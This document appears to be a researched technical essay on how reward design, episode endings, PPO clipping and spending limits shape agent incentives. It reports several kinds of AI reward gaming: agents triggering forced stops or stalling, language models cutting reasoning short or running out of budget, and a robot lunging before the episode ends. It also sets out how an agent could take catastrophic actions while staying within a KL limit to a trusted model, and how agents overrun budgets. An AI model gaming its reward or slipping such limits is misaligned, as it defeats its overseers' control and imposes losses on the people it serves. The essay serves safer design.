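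Most training code assigns zero reward to everything after an episode ends. This makes ending the episode attractive to an agent that would otherwise have received a negative total reward from that point on.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets a reward of −1 per step. Its total reward is −20 if it does the task and −1 if it triggers a forced stop on the first step, so it does best to trigger the stop at once unless finishing earns a bonus of more than 19. Adding 2 to every step's reward gives the agent +1 per step, so it now has a reason to avoid the forced stop, but also to avoid finishing. It earns 20 by doing the task and 100 by stalling until a 100-step limit, so it will stall unless the bonus for finishing is more than 80.

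In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general result for an idealised agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end its run. If they are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore reverses the agent's behaviour.

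The same bias appears in practical systems. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied agents that learn by imitating an expert, with a second network scoring how expert-like each step is. One common scoring formula always gives positive scores. In the paper's three-state example, an agent that loops once before finishing scores about 37% more than one that takes the expert's direct route. Another common formula always gives negative scores, which rewards ending early.

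Such a bias can be mistaken for skill when it suits the task. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore provides two tiny test tasks that are identical except that the reward for every step is 1 in the first and -1 in the second. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does well on the second and badly on the first.

Language models can learn to quit early too. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a penalty for each step may teach a model to cut its answer short instead of solving the problem. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same risk for a controller that decides how long another model should reason. Penalising the controller for exceeding the budget encourages it to give up on unsolved questions, so the paper's method also penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused.

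### Charging for the stop

A direct remedy is to penalize the agent for being stopped. The penalty has to be larger than what the agent saves by not continuing, which is 19 in the 20-step example.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a formula for environments without randomness. After a disaster, the agent receives −*C* on every later step. It will always prefer a safe action to an unsafe one if

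*C* > (*r*max − *r*min) / *γ*^*H* − *r*max

where *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, *γ* is the discount factor, and *H* is the longest time that can pass between the point of no return and the disaster itself.

With *γ* = 0.99 and *H* = 10, an agent that loses up to 1 per step needs a *C* of about 1.11. This is equivalent to a single penalty of 111, slightly worse than the −100 from losing 1 per step forever. An agent that gains up to 1 per step needs a single penalty of only about 11, because the disaster already takes away its future rewards.

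The charge must be larger when luck plays a part. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive the size

(*r*max − *r*min) × *D* / *K*

where *D* is the longest average time to an ending and *K* measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe one. With a cost of up to 1 per step and a *D* of 20, the charge is 20 if the agent fully controls the outcome (*K* = 1), and 200 if *K* is 0.1. With anything larger, the best policy is one that makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. Much larger charges slowed learning in their experiments. Since *D* and *K* are hard to measure, their algorithm estimates the charge from the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has learned to expect.

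This formula gives safety absolute priority over the task. A principal who accepts some risk can set a lower penalty, which also gives the agent less reason to evade the stop.

A fine can't take more money than an agent has, but a penalty in the training score has no such limit. However, if the code clips each step's reward at −1 after applying the penalty, an agent that stops immediately again loses only 1 point.

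Another remedy is to replace the per-step penalty with a discounted reward for finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of the 20-step task is worth about 0.83 at the start, while stopping early or stalling earns nothing. However, discounting also gives the agent a reason to delay losses.

### Time limits and true endings

Training runs often end at a time limit when the task could have continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes limits that are part of the task from limits that exist only to make training practical.

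If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. In one example, the agent can wait and receive no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 on every remaining step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, which earns the reward and avoids the losses. An agent that cannot see the time can't learn this plan.

Letting an agent know how much time is left can hurt the principal as well as help. If the agent's last actions cause real losses that someone else bears after the episode ends, an agent that knows the time causes more harm. Pardo and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a simulated one-legged robot. When the robot knew the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, although it would then have fallen.

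If the limit exists only for training, the algorithm should add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, a step known as bootstrapping:

- At a true ending, the learning target is the last reward, *r*.
- At a time limit, it is *r* + *γv*, where *v* is the estimated value of the situation in which the run was cut short.

With this correction, the robot trained on episodes of 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million.

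A forced stop that will also apply in deployment is a true ending. If the code treats it as a training time limit, the agent gets credit for future income that it will never receive, so overspending appears to carry no penalty. Treating a training time limit as a true ending teaches the agent to act as if nothing mattered after the limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) notes that developers often leave this choice undocumented, so a principal has to look in the code to find out which rule applies.

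### Ignoring the runs that hit the limit

Language models usually train under a limit on the length of each answer. Giving a bad score to every answer that hits the limit can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, offers two alternatives: a penalty that rises gradually as an answer nears the limit, and masking, which leaves unfinished answers out of the update.

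If training masks unfinished answers, a policy isn't penalized for running out of budget. Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, for 54% overall. Another finishes only 10% and gets 90% of those right, for 9% overall. With masking, the second policy scores higher because only finished answers count.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (*EasyPPO*, 2026) prove that if the critic, the network that predicts the reward, is accurate, full masking leads PPO to maximise the reward among finished answers. In their coding experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model, that reward rose while the share of unfinished answers approached 100%. Their remedy keeps unfinished answers out of the policy update but still trains the critic on them. The critic then predicts a lower reward on problems where the model often runs out, so finishing counts as better than predicted. This worked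 best of the three treatments they compared, although one sharp drop in reward remained.

Whether masking helps depends on why answers hit the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking helped with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, when penalties would have added a lot of noise, but that penalising unfinished answers worked better at about 32,000. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a case in which so many good answers exceeded the limit that masking discarded most of the data and learning stalled. Raising the limit solved the problem.

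The shape of the penalty also matters for agents with a budget over many steps. When Lamb and colleagues compared training objectives, agents generally kept to their budgets best when overspending received a fixed score of −1. With that penalty, failing within budget scores higher than failing over budget; the two would score the same if overspending received zero. A penalty that grew smoothly with the overspend most often gave the highest success rate at a given budget.

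### When running out of budget beats a wrong answer

A penalty for wrong answers can also make running out attractive. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −*λ* and no answer 0. If a fraction *q* of submitted answers is right, answering has an average score of

*q* − *λ*(1 − *q*)

This is negative when *q* is less than *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 20% for a penalty of 0.25. Below that threshold, training reinforces running out of tokens.

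*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) derives this result for a common method that makes several attempts at each problem and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose that five of eight attempts give wrong answers and score −1, while the other three run out of budget and score 0. The average is −0.625, so the unfinished attempts count as 0.625 better than average and the wrong ones as 0.375 worse. Training therefore favours running out of budget, though no attempt solved the problem. If wrong answers also scored 0, all eight attempts would tie and training on them would not change the model.

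The threshold applies to each problem separately, so a model can be above it on average and below it on hard problems. It can also keep a weak model from improving, because the model needs to attempt problems to improve. In Chen and Li's simplified model of learning, with a penalty of 1 and a starting accuracy of 20%, the learner recovers only if it initially attempts more than 36% of problems. If it initially attempts 25%, its attempt rate falls to zero and its accuracy stalls at about 31%.

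Their alternative is to train with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and decide afterwards which answers to submit. After training, each answer gets a score for how improbable its words were under the model, averaged over the least probable tenth of them. Problems with known solutions are then used to set a cutoff for submission. With 300 such problems and a target of 6.5%, the cutoff can let through at most 18 wrong answers. If new problems come from the same source, wrong submissions will average no more than 6.5% of all problems.

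The test used Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, with about 4,000 tokens per problem. In every case, a wrapper ended the model's reasoning early to leave room for an answer, but the answer could still run out of tokens.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 10.6% | 60.8% |
| No penalty | 41.4% | 18.9% | 39.7% |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | 50.6% |
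| Penalty of 1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 60.4% |
| No penalty, then the cutoff | 33.9% | 7.1% | 59.0% |

The model trained with a penalty of 1 ran out of budget on 58.2% of problems, compared with 36.1% for the model trained without one. It submitted about as few answers as before training, so the penalty seems to have kept it from learning to finish rather than trained it to run out. The cutoff produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the penalty.

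Training without a penalty depends on that second stage. On a harder set of problems, the model trained this way gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones (30.3% against 29.3%). The cutoff reduced wrong answers to 5.8%, but it also reduced right answers to 16.7%. With twice the token budget on the same set, the penalty-trained model with its own cutoff kept 4 percentage points more right answers. Each penalty was tested in a single training run, so small differences mean little.

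Adding an option to abstain didn't solve the problem. On the first set, the model abstained on 0.6% of problems and ran out of budget on 44.8%. Both outcomes scored zero, so the reward didn't favor abstaining, even though it used less of the budget. Rewarding every non-answer would make this worse. When the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, a reward of 0.2 for not answering raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 50% to 60%.

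A reward can also rank a wrong answer above no answer. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for none. The model then always scores higher by guessing than by running out of budget without answering. This incentive to guess is acceptable only if wrong answers do little harm.

### Checking every way an episode can end

A designer can find most of these problems before training, with a short calculation:

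1. List every way an episode can end, including a wrong result, an empty one, a forced stop, a time limit and a crash.
2. Compute the return from each ending as the code will compute it, after any clipping, discounting, masking or bootstrapping. Note the principal's real loss beside it.
3. Compute the average return from an honest attempt, using the agent's success rate on hard tasks at the start of training.
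4. Change the rewards until no other ending beats the honest attempt.

Suppose the agent in the 20-step task receives a reward of −1 for each step, +30 for a correct result and −20 if a forced stop or the 100-step limit ends the run.

| Ending | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong result after a full attempt | 20 | −20 |
| Empty result, submitted at once | 1 | −1 |
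| Forced stop, triggered at once | 1 | −21 |
| Stalling until the time limit | 100 | −120 |

The stop charge works, and a correct result has the highest return. But an agent that succeeds with probability *p* averages 30*p* − 20 from an honest attempt, which beats an empty result only if *p* is above about 63%. An agent that is still unskilled would therefore learn to submit nothing. Charging 20 for an empty result fixes this only if the code can detect empty results, and the agent could submit a single meaningless line instead. Removing the per-step charge is more robust, because an honest attempt then averages 30*p* and no failure scores above zero.

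The real losses in step 2 matter when two endings have the same return, because training then ignores which one causes the principal the larger loss. It also helps to record how often each ending occurs during training. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the reward among finished answers looked good while almost every answer was running out of budget before it finished.

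## Clipping the policy update

Limiting how far each batch of experience can change the policy affects what the agent learns, but it doesn't cap what the agent can lose. The limit protects against misleading data, though its side effect on exploration can matter as much.

### Why large updates are risky

The algorithm uses a batch of data collected under the old policy to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. These estimates are a reliable guide for updating the policy only if the agent keeps reaching the same situations and behaves as before after taking the action. Neither condition holds if the policy changes a lot.

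A bad update also affects the next batch, because the policy collects its own data. Suppose a purchasing agent tries an unreliable new supplier twice and is lucky both times. If one large update makes that supplier its usual choice, the next batch will contain mostly bad orders and few from its previous supplier.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared policy updates with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks. They trained on each batch several times and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit on the update, the average score was −0.39, because the robot did much worse than random on one task. With clipping at its best setting, the average was 0.82.

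### The trust-region guarantee

A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one for its data to be a reliable guide. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove a lower limit on how well a new policy performs:

new performance ≥ estimated performance − *C* × *D*

The estimated performance is the old policy's performance plus the gain that the advantages predict. *D* is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if they are identical, and about 0.01 if a 50–50 choice becomes 57–43. The multiplier is

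*C* = 4*εγ* / (1 − *γ*)²

where *ε* is the size of the largest advantage and *γ* is the discount factor.

An algorithm that always chooses the policy with the highest lower bound on performance never makes performance worse. The current policy's lower bound equals its actual performance, so any policy with a higher lower bound must perform better. The proof assumes exact advantages, but real training uses estimates.

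This floor is far too loose to cap losses. With a discount factor of 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, *C* is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.01 carries a penalty of 396. The estimated gain from such a small change can offset at most about 14 of that. With advantages of this size, even a complete change of policy could lose no more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the theorem allows a loss almost four times as large as the worst possible one. Reducing the penalty to 1 would require a divergence of about 0.000025, which is roughly a change in an action's probability from 50% to 50.4%.

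A simpler calculation gives a tighter limit than the theorem for an update of this size. If the divergence is at most 0.01 in every situation, the new policy can do worse than the old one by at most about 0.14 per step, or 14 in total. That limit applies to each update separately, so eight bad updates in a row could still lose 100. The theorem's limit is tighter only for much smaller changes, because its penalty shrinks with the square of the change.

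Schulman and colleagues note that the theoretical value of *C* would make training steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a limit on the divergence. Checking every situation is impractical, so TRPO limits the average divergence. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same substitution for language models. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that such a step still has a worst-case loss, which depends on the size of the limit.

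A limit on the average divergence between the old and new policies allows a large change in a rare situation. Suppose an agent always refuses orders above $1 million, and such orders come up in one situation in 1,000. If an update made the agent accept more than 99% of them, the divergence in those situations would be about 5, but the average would rise by only 0.005.

### What PPO clips

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) replaces the limit on divergence with a rule that is easier to compute. It uses the probability ratio *r*, which is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. An action with advantage *A* gets the score

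min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*)

Here *ε* sets the width of the clipping range, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside that range with the nearest endpoint. When *ε* is 0.2, a common setting, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio can fall outside the range in four cases.

| Advantage | Ratio | Score | What PPO does |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (good action) | 1.5 | 1.2 | Caps the credit for making it more likely |
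| +1 (good action) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Counts the mistake in full |
| −1 (bad action) | 1.5 | −1.5 | Counts the mistake in full |
| −1 (bad action) | 0.5 | −0.8 | Caps the credit for making it less likely |

PPO stops rewarding a policy change once an action's probability has moved 20% in the direction the data support, but it fully penalises any move in the wrong direction. The penalty for making a bad action more likely has no limit.

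PPO's clipping has the opposite effect to a loss cap, which can reward an agent for spreading its outcomes. PPO's score stops rising for large improvements but keeps falling for mistakes, so spreading the ratios can lower the average score but not raise it. For a good action, a guaranteed ratio of 1.2 scores 1.2, while an even chance of 0.8 or 1.6 scores 1.0 on average because the 1.6 is clipped to 1.2.

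The clip doesn't set a hard limit on how far the policy moves. Once a good action's ratio passes 1.2, the action no longer affects the update, but nothing pulls the ratio back. Because all actions share one neural network, updates for other actions can still push the ratio well past 1.2. *Mirror Learning* (2022) criticises PPO for not limiting the size of the update, in either divergence or ratios. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) agrees that the clip doesn't define a formal trust region, but notes that mirror learning theory gives PPO a separate guarantee of steady improvement.

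In robot tests by Schulman and colleagues, PPO's clipping worked better than more principled alternatives. Clips of different widths gave average scores of 0.70 to 0.82, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 for penalising the KL divergence directly.

### Ratios far outside the clip

An unlimited penalty for bad actions causes trouble when the data come from policies very different from the current one. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in training an agent to play the video game *Honor of Kings*. The agent learned from games played by many versions of its policy, so some probability ratios were huge. A bad action with a ratio of 10 affects the update ten times as strongly as one with a ratio of 1, and a few such actions can dominate a batch.

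Their solution, dual-clip PPO, adds a floor to the score of a bad action:

max(PPO score, *c* × *A*), where *c* is greater than 1

With *c* = 3, an action with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 10 scores −3 instead of −10.

Like a reward floor, this floor removes differences beyond the limit, so ratios of 4 and 40 score the same. The action also stops affecting the update, so if the policy has become ten times as likely to take a bad action, this batch no longer corrects it. The error should be temporary, because the new policy will take the action more often and fresh data will include more of its bad results. The trained agent beat top professional players, but that was a result of the whole system and not the extra clip alone.

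Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, go in the opposite direction. They remove the clip and subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the change:

*r* × *A* − |*A*| × (*r* − 1)² / 2*ε*

For a good action, this score peaks at a ratio of 1 + *ε* and then falls, so the objective pushes the policy back once the ratio passes that point. The penalty for a bad action rises much faster than under PPO.

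| Ratio, for an advantage of −1 | PPO | Dual-clip PPO (*c* = 3) | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | −13 |
| 10 | −10 | −3 | −212.5 |

Çağatan and colleagues compared the squared penalty with GRPO, a variant of PPO for language models that scores each answer against the average of several attempts at the same problem. On Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, GRPO became unstable when it reused each batch about 8 times, and in most set-ups it had collapsed by 16. The squared penalty stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy, although rewards rose more slowly at first. In a separate test that trained Llama3-8B on human preferences, a clipped method reduced the model's general abilities by 12–16%, compared with 4–5% for the squared penalty.

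The choice between clipping and a penalty matters only when training reuses data or splits a batch into several updates. If the algorithm uses each batch for a single update, every ratio is 1 and neither has any effect.

### How the clip changes exploration

Policy entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, and one that picks the same action 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06. Reinforcement learning often drives a language model's entropy so low that the model gives nearly the same answer every time and stops discovering better ones.

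*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this fall to the clip. At most points in a text, a language model gives nearly all the probability to one token. In a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, the top token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 training steps.

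A token with a probability of 90% can never reach an upper clip of 1.2, because its ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, whereas a token with a probability of 1% reaches the clip at 1.2%. The upper clip therefore limits the credit for making rare tokens more likely while common tokens can keep gaining probability, which lowers entropy.

The lower clip raises entropy because it mostly limits the credit for making rare tokens even rarer. If the top token's probability rises from 90% to 93%, the other tokens' combined probability falls from 10% to 7%. Their average ratio of new to old probability is then 0.7, which is below the lower clip of 0.8.

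Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive a simple rule that fits this account. For a small change to one token's score, rewarding the token raises entropy if its probability is below

*e*^(−*H*)

where *H* is the current entropy, and lowers entropy if its probability is above that. Penalising a token has the opposite effect. With two tokens at 90% and 10%, the entropy is about 0.33 and the threshold is about 72%. Rewarding the common token lowers entropy and rewarding the rare one raises it, but the upper clip restricts only the reward for the rare one.

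Park and colleagues separated the effect of the clip from that of the reward by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems and scoring each answer 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. These rewards gave the model nothing to learn, but its entropy still fell when both clips were set to 0.2. Entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models, and when the researchers drew the rewards from other random distributions. Tightening the upper clip lowered entropy further, while tightening the lower clip raised it.

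The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, which make all tokens about equally likely. Entropy then varied by less than 0.00006 over 30 passes through the data, even though they had narrowed the clips to 0.02 to make sure clipping occurred. The clip's bias therefore depends on the lopsided probabilities that pretraining produces.

Park and colleagues ran the same training update with real rewards, switching each clip on or off. On its own, the lower clip raised entropy by 0.0005 and the upper clip lowered it by 0.0016. With both on, entropy ended about 0.0009 lower than with neither. This difference is tiny, but training repeats the update many times.

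They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on four benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Clips in use | At least one of 32 attempts correct | Average accuracy of one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both, at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Lower clip only | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| Upper clip only | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Removing the upper clip let the model solve more problems at least once, but did not improve its typical attempt. The 5-point gain is larger than the variation between the three training runs, about 2.7 points. The 3.3-point fall from removing the lower clip is less certain, because the runs without that clip varied by about 4.7 points.

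A principal can also make entropy too high. With each of the three upper clips tested on the 3-billion-parameter model, entropy grew out of control when the lower clip was 0.1 but not when it was 0.15.

### Widening the upper clip

DAPO, the training recipe that introduced masking for unfinished answers, also raises the upper clip from 0.2 to 0.28 to encourage exploration. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, argue that this hardly helps rare actions, because the clip limits the change in proportion to the starting probability. They propose a clip whose width is

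√(*δ* / old probability)

so that every action can use up about the same amount of divergence. The table shows the probability at which the credit from one batch stops, with *δ* at 0.02.

| Starting probability | Clip of 0.2 | Clip of 0.28 | Width depends on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 100% | 93% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.28% | 2.4% |

DAPO lets the common action's probability rise by an extra 4 percentage points and the rare one's by less than a tenth of a point. The new clip doubles the rare action's limit and tightens the common one's. Cai and colleagues report that the new clip improved on GRPO's score by up to 60% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

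More exploration doesn't always help a model solve more problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems it could almost never solve. Widening the upper clip made entropy grow sharply, but neither that nor an explicit bonus for high entropy made noticeably more of the problems solvable.

The proposed explanation is that a rare correct answer contains tokens the model considers unlikely. One training step on that answer takes probability away from the tokens the model prefers, but is too small to teach it the answer. The model's next attempts are therefore more random, and the effect builds up over training.

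This is compatible with the benefit Park and colleagues found, because their model already solved many of its problems. If every attempt at a problem fails, every advantage is zero and clipping has no effect. Qu and colleagues had more success by giving the model the opening of a human-written solution as a hint during training. It then solved 10% more of the hard problems without hints.

### When rewards rise but the best answers disappear

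A model can also become less likely to produce its best answers while its average reward is rising. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO. Training first shifts probability towards answers that are better than average but not the best. In the paper's worst-case example, the original model needs at most about six attempts to produce a best answer. Partway through training, that number becomes exponentially large, and learning stalls because the model almost never produces the answers it needs to learn from.

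This failure happens even when the algorithm is given the exact effect of every change, so noisy data don't cause it. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent it. The penalty has to be weak to allow much improvement, and a weak penalty starts to pull the policy back only after the best answers have become extremely rare.

The remedy is to strongly penalize the policy's distance from a recent version of itself, and to update that reference version repeatedly. Each round makes a small, fairly easy improvement, and these add up. If every round is accurate enough, then on most prompts each version of the policy produces a best answer at least half as often as the original model did.

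In this theory, clipping limits how much data the algorithm needs when some ratios are large, but it does not replace the penalty. Huang and colleagues analyse a clipping range of about 0.14 to 7.4, much wider than the usual 0.8 to 1.2. They recommend a narrower clip when the penalty is stronger.

### Why closeness to a trusted model need not limit harm

Moving the reference helps the model learn, but it also lets the policy drift away from the original model. Many developers penalise distance from the original model because they trust its behaviour. PPO's clip does not limit that distance, because it compares each policy only with the one before it.

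Even a strict limit on the distance from a trusted model can allow a disaster, because KL divergence depends on how unusual an action is, not on how much damage it does. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a run and may diverge from the trusted model by an average of 0.01 per decision, for a total of 10. If the trusted model takes some action in a fraction *p* of runs, an agent that takes it in every run but otherwise behaves the same has a total divergence of ln(1/*p*). Within its limit, the agent can therefore take in every run an action that the trusted model would take only once in 22,000 runs. If that action loses $1 million, the average loss per run rises from about $45 to $1 million.

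*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is worse when the trusted model imitates someone trustworthy. A language model learns to predict what people write, and a careful predictor never completely rules out behaviour it has not seen. It therefore gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. An agent that is good at maximising reward can look for such actions and take them while diverging only slightly from the trusted model.

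The argument is mainly theoretical and concerns agents more advanced than those of 2025, which Cohen and colleagues say were too weak to fail in exactly this way. They also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result could plausibly matter in practice.

The preprint *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) instead proposes measuring the distance from a pessimistic imitator, which withholds probability from an action when it is unclear whether the trusted person would take it. It describes this as a change from "Don't do anything I would never do" to "Don't do anything I might never do". If the imitator is cautious enough, the limit is at least as strong as one based on the trusted person's actual behaviour.

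The drawback is that in an unfamiliar situation there may be no policy close to such a cautious imitator, so the agent has to ask for help. It may need human supervision indefinitely, and it would need the most in new tasks, where it has the most to learn.

### What update clipping does to incentives

Clipping the update doesn't change which actions earn more reward. At the start of each batch, when every ratio is 1, PPO's objective pushes the policy in the same direction as the unclipped objective. The clip applies to the ratio and not to the advantage, so an advantage of −50 still counts fifty times as much as one of −1. The agent therefore learns from the whole loss if the reward includes it, but limiting the update can't restore any excess loss that the reward leaves out.

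If the reward has a floor at −1, training reinforces the action in the earlier example that usually earns 1 but sometimes loses 50. A clip of 0.2 only slows this down. If the action's probability starts at 1% and is multiplied by 1.2 with each batch, it passes 50% after 22 batches. With DAPO's wider clip, it can pass 50% after 16.

The clip can also slow the correction of a mistake. Suppose the designer removes the reward floor when the agent is taking this action in 500 of the 1,000 decisions in each batch. PPO's objective stops rewarding a reduction in the action's probability once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the probability falls by 20% with each batch, the agent takes the action 500 times, then 400, then 320, and about 2,500 times in all before it stops. The clip doesn't limit the losses from those actions, so an agent that learns while handling real money needs a separate loss limit.

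## Making a spending limit hold in deployment

A $10 limit keeps an agent's spending to $10 only if something blocks the payment that would exceed it. Many systems instead add up what the agent has already spent, so they detect an overrun only after it has happened. An agent can then overspend by spending faster than the system counts, even if it isn't gambling or trying to evade the limit.

### How a limit leaks

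Suppose an agent has a $10 limit and pays $2 for each call, meaning a request to a language model or another paid service. A wrapper adds up the cost after each call and stops the agent once the total reaches $10. If the agent makes one call at a time, it stops after five calls, having spent $10. If it starts 20 calls at once, the wrapper lets them all through because the recorded total is still zero, and the agent spends $40.

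A check after each call can therefore let spending exceed the limit by nearly the full cost of all the calls in progress. Limits also leak in other ways:

- **Low estimates.** A wrapper that predicts the cost of a call may leave something out, such as the tool descriptions that go to the model along with the user's text.
- **Alerts.** An email saying that the agent has spent $10 doesn't stop it from spending more.
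- **Automatic refills.** If a prepaid account buys another $10 of credit whenever its balance runs low, the balance never stops the agent.
- **Separate counters.** Twenty copies of an agent, each with its own $10 limit, can spend $200.

### Reserving the worst-case cost

A wrapper can prevent the overrun in the example by setting money aside before each call:

1. It works out the most the call could cost, from the length of the input, the maximum length of the output and the prices.
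2. In a single step that no other call can interrupt, it checks that this amount fits within the remaining budget and reserves it.
3. If the amount doesn't fit, it refuses the call.
4. When the call ends, it deducts the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation.

As long as no call costs more than the amount reserved for it, the money spent plus the money reserved never exceeds the limit, so spending can't exceed it either. The budgeter in *Logical Induction* uses the same principle.

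The drawback is that the wrapper may refuse calls the agent could have afforded. Suppose each $2 call could have cost as much as $4. The 20 simultaneous calls then turn out as follows.

| How the limit works | Calls completed | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| Check after each call | 20 | $40 |
| Reserve $2 (exact estimate) | 5 | $10 |
| Reserve $4, drop refused calls | 2 | $4 |
| Reserve $4, retry refused calls later | 4 | $8 |

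With $4 reservations, only two calls fit at first. Once they finish, the wrapper has $6 left and can allow two more calls, one at a time. It cannot use the last $2, because the next call might cost $4.

### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects public reports of overspending, dated from 2023 to April 2026, from 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway costs. Khan searched the projects' bug reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 entries: 63 confirmed incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

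Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause, not just the 63 incidents.

| Cause | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 | 25% |
| Missing or unclear cost information | 22 | 20% |
| Inputs that keep growing as the agent works | 13 | 12% |
| Stored data that multiplies costs | 13 | 12% |
| No budget control in the software | 12 | 11% |
| Several sub-agents spending at once | 11 | 10% |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 | 5% |
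| Images and other media that multiply costs | 6 | 5% |

These shares are rough. A second person sorted the entries independently and agreed only moderately with the first on the causes, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed much more (kappa 0.84) on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. The count of 63 confirmed incidents comes from a separate grouping, so that score doesn't directly support it.

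The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed software, but not how common they are, because Khan looked for projects with signs of the problem. To reduce this bias, Khan also checked 20 popular agent projects chosen without regard to budgets and found similar reports in 12 of them, though only one person classified that sample.

The largest loss in the catalogue was about $2,150. In another case, a user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the step that condenses long conversations. Developers often fixed such bugs within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case where they prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it. A general spending limit caps the damage from a bug nobody has found yet.

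### How well reservation works, and what it refuses

Khan tested a reservation scheme on a task that made Claude Sonnet 4 retry repeatedly under a limit of 2 cents. Five existing set-ups exceeded the limit in all 30 of their runs. Three limited the number of steps or turns, and two counted spending after each call. The reservation scheme never exceeded the limit. The repeated runs were almost identical, so they are little more informative than a single run. Another 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness are better evidence, and they produced no overruns or mistaken refusals.

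A limit on steps is a particularly poor substitute for a limit on money, because the cost of a step varies so much. In another test, where the spending limit was about half a cent, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times that amount.

Checking the spending limit before each call is not enough if the wrapper records the cost afterwards. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared limit of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, but the wrapper estimated 31.

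| Method | Calls allowed | Units spent |
|---|---|---|
| Check the estimate first, record the cost afterwards | 3 | 69 |
| Check and reserve in one step | 1 | 23 |
| Give each sub-agent 20 units | 0 | 0 |

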